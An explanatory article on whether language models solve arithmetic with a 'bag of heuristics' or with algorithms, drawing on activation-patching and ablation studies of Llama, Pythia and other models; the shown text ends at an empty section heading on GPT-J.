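# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of how language models solve reasoning tasks

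## What it means to solve a task with a bag of heuristics

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Language models now do arithmetic, write software and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about how they do it. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), some researchers attribute this performance to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, and others to shallow pattern matching.

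Bag-of-heuristics accounts are a more exact version of the pattern-matching view. In these accounts, a heuristic is a simple learned rule that responds to one pattern in the input and raises the score of some outputs. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose separate effects add up to the answer, in no set order and with no overall procedure. An algorithm, by contrast, is one compact procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, whatever its size.

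Both sides of this argument accept that the models get results. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the skeptics, called these "wondrous times" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* But he suspects that reasoning models get their results mostly by "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". Working out what evidence could decide between these views requires a rough picture of how the models work internally.

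### From token to logit

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The splits don't always fall where a reader would put them. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

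Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the "=" in "47 + 38 =" can come to hold something about both numbers. Its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on every position separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and each of them does something quite simple. In the notation of *Failure by Interference* (2025), slightly simplified, the output of the whole MLP is

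$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{r})=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream at that position, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed vector. The function $\sigma$ keeps the activation $m_i$ at or near zero when the match is poor. So an active neuron adds its fixed vector to the stream, and adds more of it when the match is closer. (Many newer models compute $m_i$ in a more elaborate way, but the neuron still contributes one number times one fixed vector, as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out.)

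After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It uses the final position because attention runs only backwards, so no other position has access to the whole input. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is one unit higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as likely.

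A single neuron's direct effect on the logits is $m_i\mathbf{v}_iW_U$, so when its pattern is present, it raises the logits of certain output tokens and lowers those of others. That is nearly the definition of a heuristic. This is a slight simplification, since later layers also use the neuron's output, and most models rescale the residual stream before the final multiplication. Still, it shows why the idea comes easily to people who study transformers, the network design described here. But finding that the logits are a sum of such effects doesn't show that a model uses a bag of heuristics, because a transformer that ran a perfect addition algorithm would also compute its logits through a sum.

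If the prompt ends in "47 + 38 =" and the next token is "85", the whole calculation took place in one forward pass. Any intermediate steps happened inside the network, so researchers call this latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model instead writes that 7 and 8 make 15, then that 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, and then gives the answer. Each token takes another forward pass, and later passes can read the earlier text, so the model can build on written results instead of fitting the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers. Researchers found in 2022 that examples of written-out reasoning, or just a request to think step by step, improved models' answers to simple logic and maths problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such steps unprompted. A claim that a model "can't add" or "has learned to add" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing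 whether the model answered directly or wrote out its steps.

### How experimenters test causes

Finding a piece of information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that it does, experimenters have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Suppose a model answers 85 to "47 + 38 =" and 81 to "43 + 38 =". An experimenter saves the activations of one layer or neuron from the run with 43 and puts them into the run with 47. If the answer moves towards 81, that layer or neuron carries information about the first number, and the rest of the network uses it. If the answer doesn't change, either it doesn't matter or another part of the network carries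 the same information.

Ablation is a cruder method that switches a part off. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, sets the activations of only the chosen neurons to zero, at every token position except the first. Experimenters can also substitute a neuron's average activation or a value from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats these as distinct interventions with different effects on the network's state. The choice can matter because forcing a neuron to zero, when its activation is never zero in normal use, may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

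Redundancy makes a bag of heuristics particularly hard to study by ablating one neuron at a time. If forty rules each contribute a little to the right answer, removing any one of them may have no visible effect, and an experimenter could conclude that none of the neurons matter. It makes more sense to ablate a whole group of neurons and compare the damage with that from ablating a random group of the same size.

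### Four ways to complete "a + b ="

A model could get from "47 + 38 =" to "85" in several ways. It could have memorised a table, which for whole numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries, or about half as many if 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 share an entry.

It could use a bag of heuristics. Here is an invented one with three rules, showing what each adds to the scores of four candidate answers:

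| Rule | 75 | 83 | 85 | 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number in the forties, the other in the thirties: add 2 to everything from 70 to 88 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Last digits 7 and 8: add 2 to everything ending in 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One number from 45 to 49, the other from 35 to 39: add 1 to everything from 80 to 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

None of the three rules picks out 85 by itself, but together they give it the highest score. Without the third rule, 75 would tie with 85. Without the last-digit rule, 85 would tie with every other number from 80 to 88, including 83.

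The column method taught in school is an algorithm for addition. Working from right to left, it adds the digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ in column $i$ to the incoming carry $c_i$ and writes $(a_i+b_i+c_i) \bmod 10$. It then carries 1 to the next column if the total is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

Finally, the model could search by generating several possible solutions, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the results. To add 38 and 47, it might propose 75, 85 and 95, subtract 38 from each, and keep the one that leaves 47. This is a poor way to add, but search is sensible for tasks like factoring a large number, where checking a candidate is far easier than producing it. Search is goal-directed when the options are possible actions and the system evaluates them by how well they reach an outcome it represents.

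The methods predict different behaviour:

| Method | Errors | Pairs absent from training | Larger numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised table | Follow gaps in the training data; wrong answers need not be close | Fails | Fails at once |
| Bag of heuristics | Patterned: right size but wrong last digit, or off by exactly ten | Mostly right where familiar patterns cover the pair | Gets worse as fewer rules apply |
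| Algorithm | Rare, and linked to the number of steps, such as long runs of carries | As good as on familiar pairs | Right until layers or numerical precision run out |
| Search | Right candidate never came up, or the check failed; fewer with more time | As good as the check | Up to ten times as many candidates for each extra digit |

The predictions overlap more than the table suggests. A bag with enough rules will look like an algorithm anywhere inside the range of its training data. A real algorithm implemented in a fixed number of layers will break down on long inputs, and its errors will look much like those of a bag that has run out of rules. A model may also contain more than one method. *Failure by Interference*, a study of closing brackets correctly, attributes errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model, so a wrong answer isn't proof that the model lacks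 a sound method. These ambiguities are a large part of why researchers examine the inside of networks instead of only scoring their answers.

A shortcut is a way to reach a right answer that skips the steps a task is meant to require, and it fails when the pattern it relies on is missing. If a multiple-choice test offers 81, 85, 92 and 78 for 47 + 38, a model can pick out 85 using only the last-digit rule. So whether a heuristic is a shortcut depends partly on the test. Quanta Magazine describes work by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

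### The heuristics hypothesis

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues used the phrase "bag of heuristics" in 2025 for their account of how language models do arithmetic. Sodium (2024), a pseudonymous writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, had already proposed in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* that heuristics are a useful model for neural network computation in general. The post defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that the network learned from its training data. A lookup from the Eiffel Tower's location to Paris would count, as would a rule that adds 5 in the "dog" direction when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. In this model, every layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

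Sodium's second claim, made with less confidence than the first, is that learning many heuristics and ways to combine them is enough to reach artificial general intelligence and go beyond it. Under both claims, models may still search or plan, but any search or planning consists of heuristics.

Sodium concedes in the post that one can decompose almost anything into an infinite bag of heuristics. This makes the hypothesis consistent with every forecast of how future systems will behave. A commenter asked why, in that case, Sodium did not consider the flaw fatal.

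Sodium's definition can't help anyone choose between the four methods of addition, because it covers them all. The memorised table is a bag of a million lookup rules. The column method is a set of 200 rules (ten digits by ten digits by two possible carries), each of the form "if the digits are 7 and 8 and no carry came in, write 5 and pass on 1". All of these rules are local, simple and readable, so they fit the definition, as would the propose-and-subtract steps of the search.

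Sodium defends the hypothesis by saying that it makes one risky prediction, which is that humans will be able to understand the decomposition. The same reader replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy. Sodium answered that a network in the form of heuristics would at least be easier to understand than the raw network. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

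One way to make the idea refutable by experiment is to restrict the number of rules. For numbers of $n$ digits, a full table needs about $10^{2n}$ entries, while the column method needs 200 for any $n$. A bag should fall somewhere between the two, and should keep growing as the numbers get longer. An experimenter can therefore count how many rules it takes to recover most of a model's accuracy, and check whether that count levels off as the numbers get longer. Sodium's guess of between a thousand and a million heuristics per forward pass is too loose for this test, because a million rules would be enough for the full table for numbers up to 999.

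Another restriction concerns how rules may combine. The word "bag" hardly fits if heuristics can feed into one another without limit. If the rules only add their separate effects to the scores, the claim can be tested by patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a value in the network represents "carry 1", and we copy it from the run on 47 + 38 into a run on 41 + 32. If the answer changes cleanly from 73 to 83, and the same patch works across many other pairs, then a later step is using the result of an earlier one. Researchers call this composition, and a bag of independent rules gives no reason to expect it.

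A reasonable test of a rule's readability is whether someone who has only its description can predict when it will be active on new inputs and which answers it will favour. Single neurons may fail this test because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads them across many neurons at once, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as superposition. Sodium also asks that an explanation be faithful to what the network computes, complete, and free of unnecessary rules. Another commenter suggested numerical limits, for instance that a heuristic should depend on fewer than five others below it and pass on no more than 30 bits. Sodium agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but wanted more experiments before committing to any.

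*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) later adopted a narrower definition than Sodium's, in which a heuristic is a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. This excludes the correct comparison rule itself, which Sodium's definition would include. The paper also cautions that its heuristics give a simpler, high-level account of the model's answers and do not uniquely identify the mechanism behind them. Sodium also warns that researchers can find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, so published findings will overrepresent simple rules.

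### The level of description

Even with good restrictions in place, two correct descriptions of one network can seem to conflict. In October 2026 Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compared the way large language models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots look like little up close but form patterns from a few steps back. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) took the remark from a university newsletter and didn't name a paper, but the author, subject and date all fit *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026).

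They asked whether a network's vectors, which look like meaningless lists of numbers, follow a simple formula. The formula treats an input as a set of elements in positions: in "7 + -6 * 3", a 7 in one place, a -6 in another, and so on. Each element gets a vector $f_i$ and each position a vector $r_i$. The encoding of the whole is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues fitted this to the open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They then removed the model's own vectors for the input, at every layer, and put the formula's in their place. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks.

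McCoy and colleagues could also edit a single element. Given -2 + 3 * -4, they subtracted the formula's contribution for the 3 and added the one for an 8, which should change the answer from -14 to -34. This type of edit worked 97.8% of the time. The average across 31 types of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%, and they take the shortfall as a sign that the network only approximates a symbol system.

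So the same network is a collection of small numerical contributions at one level and something close to a structured expression at another. This is compatible with a bag of heuristics for arithmetic, because the formula describes how the model encodes the problem, and McCoy and colleagues leave for future work how later parts of the network process that encoding. A model could hold a tidy representation of 7 + -6 * 3 and still reach -11 by adding up the outputs of many partial rules. In a further test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula with certain pairings of element and position held out, then tried it on those pairings. When several pairings in an input were new, the formula did far better than a strong chance baseline on five tasks but not on the sixth, arithmetic. This leaves open whether the model has a general way of putting any number in any position or stores at least some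 of the pairings separately.

The level of description also matters when asking whether a system has goals. One issue in the long-running debate over tool AI and oracles (systems meant only to carry out tasks or answer questions) is whether a system could predict better than every human without weighing options against an outcome it represents. If bags of heuristics can predict that well, strong predictors need not have goals. If some level of accuracy requires search, training for accuracy may produce systems that search, and it becomes important to know what they search for. Sodium's post quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote around 2020 that systems trained by reward looked like grab bags of heuristics. Shah expected the heuristics to become more general in more powerful systems, but still not to "decompose naturally into an objective function, a world model, and search".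 Sodium concludes, more weakly, that any sort of high-level behaviour could emerge from lower-level heuristics. If that is right, finding simple rules in a network's neurons would not show that the network as a whole has no goals.

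## Neurons that each apply a simple rule to arithmetic

The most detailed case for a bag of heuristics comes from work on short sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models learn a general method for arithmetic or memorise the sums in their training text. They concluded that models do something in between, where single MLP neurons apply simple rules and the effects of many such neurons add up to the answer. This claim is much more specific than Sodium's hypothesis because it identifies particular neurons, which an experimenter can switch off to test it.

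They studied four open base models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and "=". The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the answer also had to be a single token, so the model had to produce all of it in one forward pass. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right on these prompts (for division, only the whole-number part of the answer counts).

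### Finding the neurons that matter

The running example in the paper is 226 − 68 = 158. To find out which parts of the model matter for it, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17, and measured

$$E=\tfrac12\left(\frac{P^*(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)}{P^*(158)}\right)-1$$

Here 38 is the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. $E$ is zero when the patch changes neither probability and large when it makes 38 much more likely or 158 much less likely.

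The parts with large effects form a fairly simple pipeline. The first MLP layer processes each number separately, with neurons that respond to features such as "greater than 100" or "ends in 8". A few attention heads then copy information to the "=" position. One attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. Six heads are enough for every operation except multiplication, which needs 20. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at the "=" position produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues checked this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the residual stream. It succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards.

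To test whether this circuit is enough, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. They divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescaled this score so that 0 corresponds to averaging out every component and 1 to the whole model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This is not the share of problems it gets right, because the score can be close to 1 even when the model's answer is wrong, as long as the right answer's logit is just below the highest one.

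Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each late MLP layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, preserved most of the score. That is 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation, and the sets for different operations only partly overlap.

### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against both numbers in the prompt. Many of the plots show stripes, bands or blocks that a person can recognise, and they used these patterns to define five families of rules.

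| Family | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A sum has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers in a subtraction are the same, so raise 0 |
| Several results (division only) | Raise a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7 |

An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covers $k$ prompts, the procedure takes the $k$ prompts on which a neuron is most active. If the rule covers at least 60% of these, the neuron counts as implementing the rule. A neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

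Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is strongly active on 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another neuron responds to results that end in 8 and raises the logits of numbers with that ending. With only these two rules, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Something else has to separate them, such as a rule for results with a 5 in the tens place.

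Each neuron contributes only a little. In an invented example, 100 active neurons each raise the logit of 158 relative to that of 168 by 0.05. The total gap is then 5, which makes 158 about 150 times as likely as 168.

Nikankin and colleagues call rules like these direct heuristics, because the neuron responds to the two numbers together and makes plausible answers more likely. Indirect heuristics depend on one number alone. For example, one neuron is active when the second number is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. Another rule applies because 226 is even. Neither fact narrows the answer much without the other number, and the vectors that such neurons add to the residual stream often don't favour sensible answers, but seem to encode features for later layers to use.

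This makes "bag" a slightly awkward word. Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an unordered combination of rules, but if later neurons use the output of indirect ones, the rules have some order. A direct rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is a condition on the answer, so a neuron that applies it must already have access to something like the difference between 226 and 68. For a range, a neuron can respond to a rough difference if the residual stream encodes the size of both numbers. Detecting that the result ends in 8 is harder, because last digits wrap around at 10. Fourier features, which earlier work had found and which represent numbers as positions on circles, would help. Nikankin and colleagues accept that finding but consider it only part of a more complex mechanism.

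### Switching the rules off

The plots and labels show only correlations, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation tests. In the first, they took one rule at a time, set all of its neurons to zero, and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. The contrast was clearest for addition, where accuracy after ablation averaged 56% on prompts that fit the rule and 86% on the others. The effect was much less specific for multiplication, where the averages were 80% and 89%.

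The paper gives two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons miss many of the prompts their rule should cover, and several other rules support the right answer on every prompt.

The second test accounts for that redundancy. For each prompt, the researchers listed all the rules that should apply and removed the neurons that best fit those rules. As a comparison, they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that don't apply. In both Llama models, accuracy fell far more when they removed the neurons for rules that apply. Removing 25 neurons per layer in the same targeted way brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

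This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, since they predict which neurons a given problem depends on. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. The rules for 226 − 68 include rules about the right answer, so the test removes neurons that raise the logits of numbers ending in 8 and numbers from 150 to 180. Removing them would also break a model that calculated 158 by some perfect procedure and then used those neurons to turn the result into logits. The probe results limit where such a procedure could be, because the answer appears in the same late layers as the rules, but they don't show whether the neurons calculate the answer or mostly express it.

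### Wrong answers and training history

A general algorithm for subtraction should work for every pair of numbers, but Llama3-8B's method doesn't. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model fails on a prompt because too few rules apply to it, or because the rules that apply contribute too little to the correct answer.

They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation, that errors come from too few matching neurons. On the correct prompts, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly larger. So the neurons for the failed prompts apparently exist, but they either activate too weakly or write vectors that favour the right answer too little. This fits the view that the model adds up small contributions, and that the total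 is sometimes too small to produce the right answer. But the difference was slight and the sample was small, and I wouldn't expect it to explain most individual errors.

A model might also start with one method and replace it during training. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with reasonable arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing the neurons relevant to a prompt also ruined accuracy at every stage. On their project page, the researchers conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

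That seems reasonable for Pythia, but Pythia is not good at arithmetic. The finished model gets 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right. (It does better at division, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0.) Because Pythia never learned to subtract reliably, we can't infer from its training history whether a stronger model would eventually replace its rules with something more general.

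### How far the labels can be trusted

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on human judgment. They chose the rule families by looking at plots, so they could only find patterns that people recognise, and they set the 60% threshold by estimating false matches by hand. The 9% of neurons without a label have no clearly identifiable pattern, but they may still be part of the bag of heuristics in some way that nobody has described yet.

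Some neurons will also match a rule that doesn't describe their behavior well, because there are so many rules to match. The remainder family alone has 83 possible conditions for each number and for the result, and there are also ranges and digit patterns. The 91% figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of arbitrary activation patterns pass the same test.

The evidence is also limited to small numbers. Llama3-8B uses 3,200 neurons for arithmetic, which is between the column method's 200 rules and the 90,601 entries of a full addition table for 0 to 300. A bag of heuristics should fall in that range, although neurons and rules don't correspond one to one. But the prompts only use numbers up to 300, so they can't show whether the neuron count keeps growing with longer numbers.

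Finally, these models read 226 as one token. People's methods depend on separating the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers into digits might work differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that even models with multi-digit tokens process the digits somewhat separately. They looked for groups of neurons whose activation depends on the sum in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then replaced one group's activations with those from another prompt. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 347 + 231 from 578 to 573.

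In Llama3-8B, this produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. However, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

Carrying turned out to be separate from computing the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into the model's computation of 347 + 231. The answer moved mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit without the carry, and much less towards 582, which has both. In the column method, adding the units produces both the digit and the carry, so Llama3-8B is evidently not using that method in its usual form.

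Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these column circuits. A rule for results from 900 to 999 is the same as a rule for a hundreds digit of 9. They found a neuron that follows this rule in the hundreds group, and one for even results in the units group. The check was small and qualitative, but it shows how the same neurons could look like unrelated heuristics in one analysis and parts of an organised system in another.

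Gemma 2 9B, which was also tested, does split numbers into digits. This changes the task, because at the "=" the model only has to produce the first digit of the answer and can leave the rest to later forward passes. It has a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens that shrinks in later layers, and none for the units. The tens group may be there to check for a carry.

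### The same neurons for symbols, stories and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models use the same neurons when a sum is written as "47 + 38 =", in Python, or as a word problem. If the rules depended on the prompt's appearance, a model would need a separate set for each format. The study ranked the important neurons separately for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as more were included, which suggests a small shared core plus neurons specific to one format.

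They then replaced the activations of all other late-layer MLP neurons with averages. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons recovered nearly the full score once the circuit included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons severely hurt performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

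Llama-3-8B often solves a multiplication problem in one format but fails it in another. It gets 97% right as Python code, 75% as plain symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took arithmetic problems that the model had solved as code or as word problems but failed as plain symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the final token only. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80 to 85% in multiplication, and the results for division varied more. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none of the failures.

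Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit for each format. That is plausible, but the repair probably copies over much of the answer itself. The copied activations come from a correct run on the same two numbers, and these neurons raise the logits of particular answers. The experiment shows that the formats share a way of expressing answers, but the original fault could lie earlier, for example in the attention heads that deliver the two numbers.

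Even with that reservation, the result doesn't fit well with the view that a language model is a collection of scattered tricks. Neurons that help compute a sum however it is presented work like a subroutine. Other parts of the model extract the numbers and the operation, and the same late layers then do the arithmetic. The subroutine may still be a bag of partial rules, but those rules respond to numbers rather than familiar strings of text, which makes them much more abstract than surface pattern matching.

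The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons were. Only 30.6% of the labelled shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same rule families in all three formats, and for multiplication only 20.1% did. Both figures are well above chance, and partial agreement was much higher. Still, a neuron that seems to detect one pattern in plain sums and a somewhat different one in code probably does something that neither label captures.

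Reuse also has limits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same additions and subtractions in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The sets of most important units for numerals and for English words had an overlap of 0.145 (shared units divided by all distinct units in the two sets). Only about a quarter of each set was shared, though this is far more than expected by chance.

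The difference in method explains part of the contrast with Naganna and colleagues, who identified their circuits only from sums the models had solved. De Varda and colleagues included wrong answers, and found that models used the numeral circuit less when they answered wrongly. A model that hardly used the circuit on a sum in words almost always failed, while using it made success more likely but not certain. So models can reuse the circuit for sums in words, but they often fail to do so.

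In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found a closer match between numerals and number words in five models. However, they compared connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, and two formats can share a layer while using different neurons in it. They also found that calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and spelling it out in words involve different circuits, so whether the arithmetic circuit is triggered depends on what the prompt asks for and not only on whether it contains digits.

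### Multiplication from the outside in

Longer multiplications make it easier to see where simple rules fail. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, with each digit a separate token, and measured accuracy for each digit of the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but on the harder problems their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

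Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of input digits a rule needs. They define a subgroup as a mapping from some of the input digits to one output digit. To measure a subgroup's quality, they set all the other input digits to zero, multiply, and count how often the chosen output digit is still right.

In 48 × 39 = 1872, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, so a rule that uses those two input digits always gets it right. The first digit is also fairly easy, because 40 × 30 = 1200 gives the rough size. The tens digit, 7, depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72, which add up to 67. A rule that leaves out any of these products can't reliably get the tens digit right.

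The accuracy curve matches how well the simplest available rules work at each position. Deng and colleagues conclude that models first learn shortcuts that use few digits and add more complicated ones only when training requires it. In their account, a model learns a series of symbol-to-symbol mappings rather than the multiplication algorithm.

They also changed the task. When they multiplied every product by 4, so that the models were taught that 13 × 10 is 520, accuracy differed only slightly from accuracy on normal multiplication. Adding 15 to every sum also made little difference. We would expect this if the models were fitting mappings between symbols, since the altered tasks have the same number of possible answers with the same frequencies. But a model that had learned to multiply could also learn an extra factor of 4, so these results don't distinguish the two explanations very sharply.

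The accuracy curve has a similar weakness, because a model halfway to learning the real algorithm would also master the outside digits first. In long multiplication, the last digit requires one product, while the middle digits require several products plus carries. The evidence shows which digits are hard to learn and in what order models learn them, but identifying the method requires examining the model's internal computations.

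*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model that learned multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, which starts training with written steps and gradually removes them. The paper examined the model's internal workings and found that it had learned to combine the distant digits that each part of the answer depends on. Ordinary training to predict the next token doesn't encourage a model to learn those connections. The shortcuts that Deng and colleagues found may therefore reflect how they trained their models more than a limit on what a transformer can calculate in one forward pass.

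## Circular number representations and the case for an addition algorithm

Fourier features, which represent numbers as positions on circles, could also let a network add. A network that places the numbers 0 to 11 around a clock face can add 6 to 8 by starting at 8 and moving forward six hours, to 2. This is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, here 12.

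Small networks trained only on modular addition learn circular representations of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, credit the discovery to Ziming Liu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they learn such representations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how these networks add, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

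On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi a/T$, and its coordinates are $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

For 8 + 6 with a period of 12, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2. The network can score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is highest for the correct answer. Two formulas and a scoring rule cover every pair of numbers in the task, so it is fair to call the Clock an algorithm.

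Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use the Pizza method, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies halfway between the points, at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP then doubles that angle. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that the MLP's neurons do this by approximating an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices. A single neuron looks like it follows an arbitrary rule, so one has to examine the whole set to see what the layer computes.

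A circular number representation therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the Clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can learn similar number representations but fundamentally different functional structures. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether circles appear reliably depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the answer takes up several tokens, each token is a sum modulo 1000, so the model must solve modular problems and learns circles. If the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the result depends on which optimizer adjusts the weights during training.

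For small networks trained on one task, the causal evidence is now good. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recorded a model's MLP activations for every pair of numbers, then discarded everything except their average and five periodic components. This preserved the model's solution, and the components were also necessary for its performance. It is harder to determine whether a model trained on general text does anything similar.

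### A helix in GPT-J

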